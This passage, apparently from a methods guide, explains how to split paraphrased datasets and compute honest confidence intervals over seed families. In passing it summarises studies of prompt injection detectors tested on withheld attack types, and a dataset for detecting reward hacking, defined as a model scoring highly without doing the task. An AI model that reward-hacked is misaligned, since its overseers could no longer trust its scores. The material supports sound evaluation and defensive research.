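A class can appear in every fold only if it has at least as many groups as there are folds, no matter how many rows it contains. If the shop writes one request for a replacement and has a language model reword it 5,000 times, the "replacement" class can go into the training set or the test set, but not both.

Boulila and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with their 500 original posts about schizophrenia. They chose a 70/15/15 split over the more common 80/10/10 to get 75 schizophrenia posts in the test set instead of 50. One post still changes the measured share of schizophrenia posts detected by 1.3 percentage points.

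Those 75 posts had a large effect on the study's main result. The best combination of models beat the best single model by 0.021 in macro-F1, which weights all four classes equally. The schizophrenia class accounted for 71% of that gain, although it made up about 0.3% of the test set. The other three classes gained an average of 0.008.

The remedies are to collect more original items, reserve a larger share of a rare class for testing, or use grouped cross-validation. More paraphrases would not have helped. Dataset builders who write their own seeds can also plan for the split. Kasneci and Kasneci wrote 60 families for each of six school subjects, with nine variants per family. A 30% development set therefore took exactly 18 families from each subject.

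### Chains of matches

Union-find joined K0 to U0 because T0 matched both, even though their similarity of 0.33 was below the threshold. This was correct here because the employees had made each message from the one before. But a few false matches can link thousands of unrelated items in the same way.

Random-graph theory gives a rough idea of when this happens. If false matches fall at random among $n$ seeds and each seed has $c$ of them on average, the groups stay small while $c$ is below 1. Above 1, a single huge group forms, and the share $g$ of all seeds that it contains satisfies

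$$g = 1 - e^{-cg}.$$

For the shop's 1,000 seeds, a false-match rate of 0.05% per pair gives $c = 0.5$, which is harmless. A rate of 0.2% gives $c = 2$ and a group containing about 80% of the seeds. Real errors cluster among similar messages, so the shop would more likely see one huge group of refund requests, but a small rise in the error rate can create it just as suddenly. The size of the largest group is therefore worth checking before every split. If it is implausibly large, the simplest fix is to have a person or a capable language model check the matches inside it.

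In some fields, genuine relatives also form long chains. *Refnd* describes a splitting tool for molecules, many of which evolved from a common ancestor or came from small changes to one successful drug. The tool links any two items whose distance is below a threshold and normally keeps each connected set of items together, as union-find does. If one such set takes up most of the data, it has two further steps:

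1. An algorithm called Leiden divides the set into communities, which have many links inside them and few between them. The tool then assigns whole communities to training or testing.
2. Some links still cross the boundary, so the tool deletes every training item that has a link to a test item.

The researchers tried this on 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill or inhibit microbes. They trained models to predict each peptide's potency, using training sets of equal size for all three ways of splitting. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured potency, averaged over ten splits.

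| Model | Random split | Clusters from MMseqs2, an older tool | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Small neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |

The neural network's lead over the linear model disappeared under the strictest split. No test peptide was supposed to be more than 50% identical to a training peptide, but MMseqs2 left many above that limit, while Refnd left only a few.

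However, the deletions removed roughly a fifth of the data, a loss the paper describes as small. The three sets that Refnd produced contained about 8,870 peptides on average. To set the threshold, the researchers recommend measuring how close typical new data are to the training set and aiming for similar distances in the test.

Deleting direct neighbours does not break every connection either. If the tool put K0 and T0 in training and U0 in the test set, it would delete T0 but keep K0, which differs from U0 by two words. A builder with recorded lineage should therefore keep families whole and divide a chain only where a search inferred the link between two seeds.

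Another approach is to search for the best split directly. *Refnd* lists DataSAIL, a method that Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina published in 2025, as one that treats splitting as a combinatorial optimisation problem. A simple problem of this kind gives each pair of seeds a similarity $s_{ij}$, writes $z_i$ for the set that seed $i$ goes into, and looks for the assignment that minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[z_i \neq z_j],$$

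where the indicator is 1 if the two seeds are in different sets and 0 otherwise. The sets must also have roughly the intended sizes, or the best answer would be to put everything in one of them. In the shop's example, keeping K0, T0 and U0 together costs at most 0.08, from the pair K0 and D0. Separating U0 from the other two would add about 0.81.

This formulation still produces a split when every item has some link to every other, whereas union-find would put all the items in a single group. But it minimises leakage without guaranteeing that there is none, so a builder should add a rule that keeps each seed family in one split. It also requires a similarity for every pair of items, which Refnd avoids by using an approximate search.

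### Missing lineage

If nobody recorded which seed each row came from, the best repair depends on what the file still contains. If the file marks the altered rows, the builder can match each one to the most similar seed, as Boulila and colleagues did. A wrong match could leave an altered row in the training set and its true seed in the test set.

When that happened because two originals were nearly identical, the later search by meaning should flag the test post, because it closely resembles the training post that the researchers mistook for the parent. But that search compared test posts only with original training posts, so it would not have found a misplaced copy directly, though the wording search did cover the copies.

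A safer repair is to delete all the paraphrases and split the originals, which avoids guessing which original each paraphrase came from. This loses the extra training data, but Piedboeuf and Langlais found that training on paraphrases often helps little more than repeating the originals.

When nothing distinguishes originals from variants, the builder has to search the whole dataset for related rows and group the matches. A missed match can leave a family divided between the training and test sets, and a false match can start a chain that links unrelated families. A builder who still has the original prompts or the paraphrasing model's output logs may be able to use those instead to trace which original each variant came from.

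## Choosing what to hold out

The unit held out determines what claim the test score supports. Splitting by seed family suits a model that must handle new items from the same source as its training data. For other uses, a builder can hold out a smaller unit, such as a single row, or a larger one, such as every text from one collection.

### A ladder of units

| Unit kept on one side | What is new in the test set | Claim that the score supports |
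|---|---|---|
| Row | Only the wording | The model copes with new wordings of items it has trained on |
| Seed, with its variants | The item | The model copes with new items from the same source |
| Template | The pattern behind the item | The model does not depend on patterns it has trained on |
| Topic or attack type | The subject, or the kind of attack | The model copes with subjects or attacks absent from training |
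| Source dataset | The writers, the format and the method of collection | The model copes with data that other people collected in another way |

In the shop's file, K0, T0 and U0 are three seeds that share a template, in which something ordered on Monday arrives with a cracked part. A builder can hold out a topic only if it is not the label. The shop could keep all messages about kitchenware out of training, but if it kept out all refund requests, the classifier could never predict "refund".

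Research on turning English questions into SQL has also moved toward stricter splits. According to *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022), early datasets split pairs of questions and queries at random. Later ones kept all pairs with the same query on one side of the split, and later still, all pairs from the same database. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) adds a template split, which replaces column names as well as values in each query with placeholders. Earlier splits replaced only the values, so two queries with the same structure but different columns could still end up on opposite sides.

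### When variants of known seeds belong in the test set

A random split of rows inflates the score only if the score is meant to estimate performance on new items. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, who proposed splitting by query, also defend the older split by question for some purposes. They argue that if a dataset covers everything users might ask, new wordings of known queries fairly test whether the system can handle variation in phrasing. Their dataset of students' questions about courses has 4,570 questions for 211 distinct queries, and they consider matching questions to queries a difficult problem in itself.

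Suppose the shop has 40 help pages and wants a classifier that picks the right one. If the pages answer every question customers ask, each new message is in effect another wording of one of 40 known questions. Holding out a question would force the classifier to choose a page it had never trained on. The same problem arises in tests of fact recall. A shop that fine-tunes a language model on its returns policy may want to test whether the model can give the deadline when a customer asks in unfamiliar words. The deadline has to be in the training data, because no model could work out an arbitrary number of days.

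These are good reasons to keep variants of known seeds in the test set, as long as whoever reports the score calls it accuracy on new wordings of known items. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues give an example of what this score does not measure. A system may have trained on questions about which courses a professor teaches and which courses meet on Fridays. The split by question does not show whether the system can answer a question that combines the two.

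The claim that the list is complete needs evidence too. The shop could read a month of real messages and count how many match none of the 40 questions.

Even for this purpose, a random split of paraphrases is a crude test. The same language model wrote both the training and test wordings, and some test rows, like K1, barely differ from a training row. It would be better to train on every known question and test on wordings written by people who had not seen the training data.

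### The dispute over random splits

Gorman and Bedrick (2019) argued that researchers comparing language-processing systems should use random splits instead of the fixed "standard" split that comes with a dataset, because the two can rank systems differently. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) that both kinds of split overstate real performance. They trained models for seven tasks and compared the scores under several splits with scores on separate samples of similar text. For one deliberately hard split, they picked a random point in the data and used the examples closest to it as the test set, so that the test set differed as much as possible from the training set.

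Most scores in the table are the share of a simple baseline's error that the model removes, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline. The last row is an error, so lower is better.

| Task | Random split | Hard split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
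| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Estimating translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

The random split overestimated performance on all seven tasks. The hard split overestimated it on four and underestimated it on the other three, but its estimates were closer on average. The random split also ranked two versions of the part-of-speech tagger in the wrong order. Removing one layer lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.952 under the random split but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample.

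The new samples came from a different news agency, a later day or a later year, and language varies between sources and over time, so these gaps do not measure leakage between similar rows. They show that a random split is a poor guide to performance on text from other sources or dates, even text that users would expect the model to handle, but not that a random split of independent items misjudges performance on more items from the same source. Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independently collected test sets or, only if that is not feasible, several deliberately biased splits.

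Other researchers worry that strict splits understate performance. In medical research, the debate has been over whether to split by patient or by individual record. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, favour splitting by patient when a model will diagnose new patients. In a reply, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, M. A. Little argues that even with this split, a complex model can pick up a link between who people are and whether they are ill.

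*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of minipigs, describes cross-validating both by record and by subject as current best practice, on the understanding that the first overestimates performance and the second underestimates it. The study had three samples from each of 24 animals and trained on 22 animals at a time. With so few animals, the two held out may differ markedly from the rest.

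In the earlier example, the shop's classifier scored 96.8% under a random split but got only 75% of messages from new seeds right. A family split might slightly understate the final classifier's accuracy, because the shop can retrain on all 1,000 seeds after testing a version trained on 800. The shop can estimate the size of this effect by training on 400, 600 and 800 seeds and seeing how fast the score rises. There is no reason to expect the extra 200 seeds to add ten points or more, so it would be a mistake to place the true accuracy halfway between the two scores.

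The worry is better founded for splits that seek out hard cases. In *Splytters*, Larson and Shah (2026) present software with 31 ways to split a dataset. They tried eight deliberately hard ones on CLINC-150, a collection of 22,500 requests with 150 intents. A simple classifier scored 97.7% under a random split, and the hard splits lowered that by 4.3 to 18.8 points. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, the drops ranged from 5.0 to 36.1 points. Changing only the number of clusters in one method moved its result by a median of 15.9 points across twelve datasets of text, images and sound.

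A lower score on one of these splits therefore does not show how much a random split inflates the score. Larson and Shah warn that having so many splits to choose from makes it easy to pick one that makes a model look bad, or good. They advise reporting results on the random split alongside those on any other, with the splitting method, its settings and its random seeds. Making the training and test sets different does not guarantee a harder test. One method separated film-review sentences almost perfectly by length, with averages of 7.2 and 15.3 words, but accuracy did not fall.

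A split by seed family still assigns groups at random. An unusual seed is no more likely to end up in the test set than a typical one, so the split is not hard in this sense. The argument for random assignment still applies to a paraphrased dataset, as long as the builder assigns independent units rather than individual rows.

### Grouping by whatever carries the label

A split can keep groups intact and still leak if the rows are grouped by the wrong attribute. Suppose the shop rewords every seed in four styles and holds out all the rows in the formal style. No style appears on both sides and no text repeats, but for every formal test row, the training set contains paraphrases of the same seed with the same label. The split is a reasonable way to test how well a model handles an unfamiliar style, but it is useless for testing how well the model handles new messages.

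Bayizere made a similar mistake in the first version of KinyaMed, the Kinyarwanda triage corpus. It had a million rows in four languages, generated from 184 symptom phrases. One of its two splits put each group entirely in training or entirely in test, but leakage still affected all 114,321 test rows because the groups shared phrases. The phrase determined the label, so a split that didn't hold out phrases left the answers in the training data.

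The second version is in Kinyarwanda only and has 330,000 rows from 165 phrases. This time the data was split by phrase, with 150 phrases (295,575 rows) in training and 15 (34,425 rows) in the test set. A phrase was still too small a unit to hold out, because many symptoms had two phrases that described the same condition and had the same label, one for patients describing themselves and one for someone describing a relative.

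Comparing texts could not reliably match these pairs. The two phrases for fever with a rash had a word-level Jaccard similarity of 0.40, far below the project's near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. When Bayizere grouped phrases by whether one contained the other, the two versions ended up in separate groups for 60 of the 61 symptoms that had both. That count comes from the project's notes, and no surviving script reproduces it. Grouping phrases by the symptom listed in the authoring record solved the problem, which is another reason to record lineage while writing the data.

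Correct grouping also showed how few distinct sentences the test set contained. Bayizere used some of the 15 test sentences to decide when to stop training. The remaining 17,942 rows came from nine sentences. One sentence supplied half of those rows, and a single sentence supplied the entire "routine" class. The project's evaluation software counts sentences instead of rows, so it did not report a score.

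A builder who wants scores at two levels of holdout needs to train a separate model for each. KinyaMed's second version had two splits, and each split's training set included every row that the other held out. Scoring one model on both test sets would have compared a clean test with a completely leaked one.

The unit to hold out changes if something other than the content determines the label. Bayizere notes that in authorship attribution, or in classifying how formal a text is, a reworded text can be a new observation. If the shop wanted to identify which of several language models had reworded a message, and each model had reworded every seed, recognising the kettle complaint would not reveal which model had reworded it.

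### Two studies of prompt injection detectors

Prompt injection detectors have to cope with attacks that their builders did not foresee, so researchers have tested them on types of attack left out of training. Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, on prompts assembled from shared parts. The model scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool that Akhi had held out. On a separate test set, which included three attack types absent from training, the same set-up scored 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs.

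The second test set used new documents, new attack wordings and new harmless instructions as well as the withheld attack types, so the drop of almost 25 points is not a measure of leakage between reworded prompts. About 66% of the prompts in that set were attacks, and 60% of those attacks belonged to the withheld types.

Akhi's results by category, from a repeat of the experiment that scored 75.3%, show where the points were lost. The detector caught all 323 attacks of familiar types, even though their documents and wording were new, but only about 45% of the 488 attacks of withheld types. Those misses account for about 22 of the 24.7 points lost. The rest came from harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged. Shared wording may have helped the detector reach 100% on the random split, but losing most of that help lowered its score only a little.

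Another experiment by Akhi separates the effects of templates and attack types. Adding 24 examples of the two larger withheld types to the training set raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test set of the remaining attacks of those types and all the harmless prompts. The detector did just as well when the test attacks used templates absent from the 24 examples (97.6%) as when they reused the same templates (97.2%). Judged by the ladder's third claim, the detector did not depend on known templates.

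But the detector had learned from the examples to flag a format rather than recognise an attack. Akhi also wrote harmless prompts in unusual formats similar to those of one withheld type. The detector correctly passed 92.0% of them before the 24 examples and only 9.3% afterwards. A high score on new templates can therefore come from a shortcut that works on all of them, unless the test includes harmless items of the same form.

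Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, held out one whole dataset at a time. Fomin pooled about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and trained linear probes on language models' activations to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. With the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 under ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, a gap of 8.4 points. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

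Most of this gap probably has little to do with rewording. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can predict the label from the dataset's format. A classifier trained to name the dataset from the same activations was right 89.1% of the time. This shortcut works under ordinary cross-validation but fails on an unfamiliar dataset. Fomin also found a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mix of both classes, so single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap. A new dataset also brings new kinds of attack and new subjects.

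Fomin's AUC pools scores from separately trained probes, each with a different dataset held out. Those scores may not be on quite the same scale, which could have widened the gap. An audit also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in other datasets. Holding out one dataset leaves these copies in training, which could make the lower score too high and the gap too small. Fomin did not compare a random split with one that keeps reworded prompts together within each dataset, so the share of the gap due to paraphrases is unknown.

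The same study shows that the top two levels of the ladder can switch order. Most of its datasets covered one category of prompt, so holding out a category removed several datasets at once. For direct requests for harmful content, accuracy was 71.1% when Fomin held out one dataset at a time and 44.6% when both datasets in that category were held out. The strictness of a split depends on how much related material remains in training, not on whether the held-out unit is called a dataset or a category.

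### Choosing the unit from the intended use

Saeb and colleagues write that a clinical model's validation set should relate to its training set in the same way as the data expected in use. A builder can apply this by listing what will be new to the model in use and what will be familiar. The test set should hold out the largest unit that will be new, and the training set should keep what will be familiar. The builder then has to check that the chosen groups contain everything that reveals a test row's label.

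A project may need to hold out different units for different tests. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combines eleven datasets for detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. To test transfer between sources, it holds out one source at a time. To test transfer between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, it keeps all responses to the same prompt in one set, because several sources pair a prompt with both an honest and a cheating response. It matches prompts by exact text, so a prompt and its paraphrase could still end up in different sets.

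The shop's message classifier will handle familiar categories and mostly familiar products, but the customers and their complaints will be new. The unit to hold out is therefore the seed family, with edited copies of a seed kept in the same group. Because an employee wrote the seeds, real customers are also a new source of messages, and the shop should add a test set of real messages as soon as it has some.

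Some future messages will probably be close to ones in the training set. If the shop finds that this is true of 30% of real messages, and its classifier gets 97% of those and 75% of the others right, the expected accuracy is

$$0.3 \times 0.97 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.816.$$

A random split of families of five would in effect assume that the figure is over 99% instead of 30%.

A prompt injection detector will encounter new attack types and new sources at least some of the time. The builder should hold out each in turn and report detection rates for familiar and unfamiliar types separately, because the proportion of each in a test set is arbitrary. Akhi's detector caught about 67% of the attacks in its test set, most of which were of withheld types. If one attack in ten were of an unfamiliar type, and the detection rates for familiar and unfamiliar types stayed the same, it would catch about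 94%. That figure would fall if attackers noticed which types the detector misses and used them more often.

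## How many independent items a paraphrased test set contains

A grouped split keeps rewordings of the test items out of the training set, but the test set may still contain many rewordings of the same message. A classifier that misclassifies the kettle complaint in one wording will probably misclassify it in others, so its predictions within a family of rewordings tend to be right or wrong together. If all families are the same size, this does not bias the score, but it makes the score less precise than it would be with the same number of independent rows.

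Suppose the shop holds out 50 seeds and tests on 20 rows from each, and the classifier gets 80% of the 1,000 rows right. The usual standard error, which measures how much a score would vary between samples of independent rows, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. But if the classifier got each family either entirely right or entirely wrong, the test would contain only 50 independent results, and the margin would be 11.1 points.

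### The design effect

Most test sets fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, $r$, is the share of variation in results that lies between seeds rather than within them. It is 1 if all rows from a seed have the same result, and 0 if one row's result doesn't help predict the result of another row from the same seed.

Let $m$ be the number of test rows per seed and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single result. The average over one family then has the variance

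$$\frac{1}{m^2}\big[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1 + (m-1)r\big].$$

The factor $1 + (m-1)r$ is the design effect. Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys that sample several people from each neighbourhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to classifiers tested on several texts per person. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent rows that would give the same precision.

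With 20 rows per seed and $r = 0.8$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.8 = 16.2$. The shop's 1,000 rows give about as much information as 62 independent rows, so the margin of error grows from 2.5 to 10 points.

| Correlation $r$ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 4.2 points |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | 6.4 points |
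| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | 8.0 points |
| 0.8 | 16.2 | 62 | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 20.0 | 50 | 11.1 points |

Adding more paraphrases would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 62.5, the number of seeds divided by $r$. Testing on the 50 originals alone would give a margin of error of 11.1 points, so the other 950 rows narrow it by only about one point.

New seeds reduce the margin of error much more than additional paraphrases of existing seeds do. In Anglin's example of 400 texts, with 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error is 4.3 points with ten texts per person and 9.3 points with 50.

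If family sizes vary a lot, using the ordinary average of $m$ underestimates the design effect, because most rows belong to large families. The size-weighted average, $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, is a better value. In a collection of 946 documents analysed in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the average document has 14.8 sentences, but the size-weighted average is 26.4.

### Measured correlations

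Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors on three benchmarks with and without an adjustment for related questions. The adjustment made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, both of which ask several questions about each passage. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on the same question in different languages.

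Of these groups, MGSM's translations are the most similar to a seed family. With $r = 0.28$, the shop's 1,000 rows would be equivalent to about 158 independent items, and the margin of error would be 6.2 points.

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,180 multiple-choice questions generated from 118 maintenance rules written by engineers. Its 95% margins averaged 1.28 points when questions were treated as independent and 4.14 points when rules were. The paper reports a correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule and an effective sample size of about 130, but its other results contradict these figures. With a correlation that high, the models' accuracy on individual rules would have a standard deviation of about 0.4, but the measured value was 0.222. The wider margins imply a correlation of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500.

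Repeated answers to identical text can agree more closely than answers to paraphrases. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same language model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a lower correlation among answers to the same prompt, but 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

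| Source and data | What related rows share | Rows per group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, RACE-H | Passage | 3.3 | about 0.1 |
| De Silva and colleagues | Maintenance rule | 44 | about 0.2 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 20 | 0.26 |
| Miller, MGSM | Question, in ten languages | 10 | 0.28 |
| Miller, DROP | Passage | 16 | about 0.5 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Item, rated repeatedly | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 |

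The figures for Miller and for De Silva and colleagues are approximate because they are derived from published margins and average group sizes. None of the groups consists of paraphrases in one language with a shared label, so the value of 0.8 in the shop's example is an assumption. It is fairly pessimistic compared with most of these results.

A builder can measure $r$ by dividing the standard error with the adjustment by the standard error without it, squaring the ratio, subtracting 1 and dividing by $m - 1$. The result applies to one model and one measure. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, the effective sample size for the same documents fell by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, depending on where the researchers set a cut-off.

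### Computing the interval over seeds

A builder who has the row-level results does not need to estimate $r$ first. The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for related questions, takes the correlation directly from the data. If $s_{ic}$ is the result on row $i$ of seed $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the overall score, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{ic} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

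The inner sum adds the deviations within one family before squaring them. At 80% accuracy, a family with all 20 rows wrong has a total deviation of $20 \times (-0.8) = -16$, which contributes 256 when squared. Squaring each row's deviation before adding would give 12.8. A family with 16 rows right and four wrong contributes nothing, because its deviations cancel.

Resampling whole seeds, known as a cluster bootstrap, also works for scores such as F1 that are not simple averages:

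1. Draw 50 seeds at random from the 50 in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the rows of each drawn seed, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that resampling individual rows would repeat the original mistake. Bayizere, whose test set had nearly 18,000 rows from nine sentences, explains that resampling rows estimates how the score would change with more variants of the same sentences, while resampling sentences estimates how it would change with different sentences.

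A simpler method is to average the results within each seed and treat the 50 averages as the data. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{50}$. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether chatbots refer distressed users to professional help, did this with prompts that included five rewordings of each questionnaire item, averaging the results within 42 symptom groups. When results within a group are only weakly related, the group averages vary less and the standard error shrinks. The method therefore does not assume a correlation of 1, which is the paper's reason for calling it conservative.

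With all these methods, the unit should be the group that the split kept together. The shop should count K0, T0 and U0 as one unit because employees made each from the one before. If many seeds share a template, the shop can repeat the calculation with templates as the unit. *SameFact* (2026), which tests whether models respond consistently to the same safety facts, did this with 43 template families, and its main findings held.

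### When averaging by seed changes the score

Averaging within each seed first leaves the score unchanged if every seed has the same number of rows. The score changes if some seeds have more rows than others and the classifier does better or worse on those seeds.

Suppose 40 of the shop's seeds have five rows each and the other ten have 80 each. If the classifier gets 70% of the rows right in the small families and 90% in the large ones, its accuracy is 86% averaged over rows but 74% averaged over seeds. In the results of De Silva and colleagues, the leading model scored 77.4% over questions and 75.9% over rules. The next four models also scored lower over rules, by 1.3 to 1.9 points.

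The average over seeds is usually the better choice for a paraphrased dataset, because the builder decided how many times to reword each item. The average over rows makes sense if the number of rows reflects how often an item occurs in use, as it might for repeated purchases. If some classes are rare, the builder should also report each class separately, because a class with few seeds has almost no effect on the overall score when every seed has equal weight.

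### Comparing two models

Two models tested on the same rows often do poorly on the same seeds. Miller therefore subtracts one model's result from the other's on each row, which cancels out difficulty that affects both models equally, and calculates the clustered standard error of the differences. Widening each model's margin separately and checking whether the two intervals overlap can hide a real difference.

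Treating questions rather than rules as the independent unit can change a study's conclusion. De Silva and colleagues first ranked models by their wins and losses on individual questions, and concluded that the leader had a small but statistically significant advantage over its nearest rivals. They calculated the intervals behind that conclusion by resampling questions, not rules. When they compared the top two models rule by rule, the difference was far from significant (p = 0.51).

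The correction does not always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares language models' research proposals in 1,200 pairs, with six pairs for each of 200 research contexts. Resampling contexts instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the most common ranking stayed the same.

The number of seeds also limits how small a difference a test can detect. In an example with typical assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions. Under the same assumptions, a test with 50 independent seeds could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

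### When there are too few seeds

With few seeds, even an interval calculated over seeds can be too narrow. Anglin simulated classifiers with 90% accuracy on about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, with a correlation of about 0.1. A 95% interval that ignored the grouping by person contained the true accuracy about 65% of the time. The ordinary cluster bootstrap did better, but with fewer than 20 people its intervals still contained the true accuracy less than 90% of the time.

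Two of Anglin's methods came close to 95%. One uses the effective sample size, reduced further to account for the small number of people, in a standard interval for proportions. The other resamples people and then texts within each person. It also adds an artificial person with one right and one wrong result, which matters most when a classifier makes almost no errors. If the shop's classifier got every row right, the cluster bootstrap would return 100% every time, giving an interval with zero width.

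Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with up to 100 questions and found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate was reliable at every size. They did not test Anglin's adjusted intervals, and their simulated correlations were much higher, with a median of about 0.6. The Bayesian method is therefore the safer choice for a small test set whose paraphrases mostly succeed or fail together.

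The same problem occurs in real studies. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, using 84 answers for each of 20 items. With only 20 items, whether one effect on harmful answers was significant depended on the method. A standard test gave p = 0.025, but resampling items gave p = 0.18. The researchers kept the first result because a few resamples with almost no variation in harmful answers had distorted the second.

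Zhao's agent data have a similar limit. The 0.046 gain in AUC on tau-bench has a 95% interval of −0.005 to 0.100 when tasks are resampled, so it may be zero. For SWE-agent, Zhao gives no such interval because too few tasks had a successful run. Leaving out the interval is sometimes the right decision, because no formula can make up for having too few seeds.

### What to report

Miller suggests printing the number of groups next to the number of questions. For a paraphrased test set, the shop's result would look like this:

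| Seeds | Rows | Rows per seed | Accuracy | 95% interval over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 70% to 90% |

If family sizes vary, the builder should report the average and largest sizes, and whether the score is an average over rows or over seeds. The builder should also report the number of seeds in each class, because a test set with 50 seeds may include only three requests for a replacement.

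The builder should also save each row's result with its seed identifier, so that others can recalculate the interval. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does the calculation. For one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the researchers had only overall rates for sets of 670 answers, so they could not resample prompts. They instead calculated the interval as if they had 52 observations, one for each prompt.
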